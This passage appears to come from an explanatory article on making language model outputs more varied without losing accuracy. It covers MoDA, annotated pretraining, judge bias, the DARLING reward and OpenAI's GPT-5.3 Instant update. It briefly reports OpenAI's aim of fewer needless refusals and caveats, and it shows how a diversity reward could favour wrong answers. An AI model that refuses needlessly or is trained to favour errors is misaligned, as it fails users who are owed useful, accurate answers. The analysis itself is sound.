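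The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to develop differences between them. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the original Qwen3 8B named 18 different shades and the MoDA version named 40. Adding role numbers to an untrained model's prompts worked less well, and MoDA's answers were 77% more varied by the embedding measure.

| Measure for Qwen3 8B | Original, reasoning off | MoDA, reasoning off | Original, reasoning on | MoDA, reasoning on |
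|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between answers to open-ended prompts | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.136 | 0.909 |
| Quality of varied answers on NoveltyBench | 4.58 | 5.47 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy of single answers on seven standard tests | 62.9% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

With reasoning off, the model improved on all three measures, but more than four-fifths of the rise in accuracy came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The original model scored only 22.2% on TruthfulQA with reasoning off, compared with 64.9% with reasoning on, so MoDA may partly have fixed a problem with how the original model handled that test. Accuracy on school mathematics rose only slightly, from 84.5% to 86.7%.

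With reasoning on, quality on NoveltyBench fell by almost a third, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. The average distance of 0.909 between MoDA's answers is also suspiciously high, because Jiang and colleagues found distances of 0.8 to 0.9 between answers to unrelated prompts. Some of MoDA's answers may have been off topic, although the two studies may have used different encoders.

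MoDA's accuracy scores come from the standard mode and its variety scores from the varied mode, so the results show that a model can learn to vary its answers on request and still answer ordinary questions well, but not that its varied answers are equally reliable. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles gave six different titles, including *The Great Gatsby*, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Measured by embeddings, these are different answers, but a reader would notice a new pattern of titles containing "night".

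*PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the PRISM prompt set, also lets users switch variety on. It uses this ability in later training too. In mathematics and programming, a model trained with PRISM kept its variety through reinforcement learning, while one trained with standard supervised fine-tuning did not.

### Choosing the subject before writing

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer and, as a side effect, what to write about. If most of the example stories are about a kind young girl in a cottage, the model learns both to tell stories well and to write about kind young girls. Springer and colleagues use short labels, called annotations, to separate the two.

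Before pretraining, another language model adds labels to the start of each passage of the training text, giving details such as topic, place and people. Pretraining then teaches the new model to generate labels as varied as those in the training text, followed by text that fits them. The fine-tuning examples also have labels, but the loss ignores them, so fine-tuning improves the writing without directly changing how the model picks a subject. When someone uses the finished model, it first generates labels, which the software hides, and then the answer. Asked for a story that begins "Once upon a time", one such model first wrote labels for Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, while the ordinary version wrote about a girl named Alice.

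The team measured variety in stories by labelling eight features, such as setting and genre, and calculating how unpredictable each one was. At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, the ordinary fine-tuned model 6.88 and the annotated model 8.30, so annotation prevented about 85% of the loss. The annotated model's average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary model. On school mathematics, it scored 36.4%, compared with 35.4%.

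Of the training methods described here, this one has the clearest result on both numbers, but it is the hardest to adopt. Adding labels only at the fine-tuning stage gave much less variety, so a developer has to pretrain a new model on labelled text. The largest model in the experiment was very small by current standards. It also had no reinforcement learning afterwards, and that step could narrow the choice of labels again.

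### Changing the judges and the examples

Developers can also change the feedback by having judges rate accuracy and style separately. They can then use the accuracy ratings to reject wrong answers, without ranking the correct ones by style. All correct answers then get the same reward, so the judges' typicality bias doesn't affect the score. HelpSteer's separate ratings would allow this, but Zhang and colleagues used them only to measure the bias. However, judges could no longer teach the model to prefer clear writing to clumsy writing.

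Recruiting more varied judges would do little on its own, because training on a single reward score still turns a modest majority preference into nearly all of the model's answers. Suppose new judges change the split between two equally common poems from 73:27 to 60:40. At β = 0.1, according to the formula for the optimum, the model would still produce the majority's favourite 98% of the time. Developers would therefore also need a training method that preserves more than one favoured answer, such as MARA or DARLING.

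Better evidence supports training on more varied examples. Olmo 3 regained variety when its examples came from more sources, though their format changed too. Springer and colleagues ran a more controlled test, fine-tuning models on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics also wrote about fewer.

Varied examples can also improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems each, then trained three smaller models on the problems. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the smaller models' average score from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

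Factual and open-ended prompts need different rewards. Suppose a model answers a question about a birthday eight times, giving six correct answers and two different wrong ones. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality by its diversity score. Each correct answer differs from only two of the other seven, so its diversity score is 0.29, while each wrong answer scores 1. If a program checks the date, the wrong answers still get a reward of 0. But if a reward model gives the wrong answers a quality of 0.5 and the correct ones 1, the rewards are 0.5 for wrong answers and 0.29 for correct ones, so training would favour the errors. A reward for variety is therefore safest where a program can check the answers or where many answers are good.

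Prompts are hard to sort into these two groups because many belong to both. For example, a wedding speech can be written in many ways, but the couple's names have to be correct.

### GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI tried to improve accuracy and style together in an update to ChatGPT's most-used model on 3 March 2026. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promises fewer needless refusals and caveats, a less preachy tone and fewer stock phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." It attributes these changes to users' feedback.

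| Test | Fall in hallucination rate with web access | Without web access |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law, finance and other high-stakes subjects | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | 22.5% | 9.6% |

These are relative falls, so if the earlier rate on high-stakes questions was 10%, a fall of 26.8% would bring it to 7.3%. OpenAI doesn't give the actual rates. The flagged conversations probably favour the new model, because users flagged them for mistakes that older models made.

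The update shows that a developer can cut caveats and errors in the same release, so accuracy doesn't require a preachy tone. Its effect on variety is unclear, because OpenAI published no measure of it. To show that the new model writes with more range, the company compares one poem from each version about a Philadelphia mailman's last day. The new poem is more specific, but both have rowhouses, stoops, a waving neighbour and an unusually light load. Measuring variety would take many poems from each model.

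Some habits also survived the update in OpenAI's own examples. When a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, the old model first tells them they aren't broken, which OpenAI calls unhelpful. The new model's first sentence also reassures people that there is usually nothing wrong with them. The new answer has nine numbered headings, up from six, and both answers say near the end that the possibilities are "very different" problems. OpenAI also says it wants ChatGPT's personality to be more consistent across conversations, which may reduce variety. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* notes that the update involved some safety trade-offs.

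In October 2026, OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It reasoned that more capable models need to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. Removing the guidance may allow more variety, but it doesn't undo habits a model has already learned.

### What to do for each kind of task

Variety has little value to someone asking a factual question. One answer in the model's standard mode is enough, and anyone who asks for several should treat them as possibilities to check. For these questions, developers should reward the model for answering correctly or admitting that it doesn't know, and should not add a bonus for variety.

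For names, gift ideas or research questions, the easiest way to get more variety is to ask for a long list in one message. Zhang and colleagues requested 20 short answers at a time, but only five stories or jokes, because quality falls when a model produces too many at once.

For a story or a poem, it makes sense to ask for five short outlines with different settings and characters, choose one and have the model write it in full. A user who already knows the setting or the main character's name should supply it, since the model tends to make its usual choices for whatever the prompt leaves open.

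In mathematics and programming, extra attempts are worthwhile if a program can test them. Developers can reward different correct solutions with the least risk here, because the test ensures that wrong solutions get no reward for being unusual.

Advice and disputed questions usually call for a single answer that sets out the main options, not several answers that each argue for one.

A user who needs both correct facts and fresh prose can first get the facts and check them, then ask for several versions based only on those facts. Each version still needs a final check, because a model can introduce an error while rewriting.
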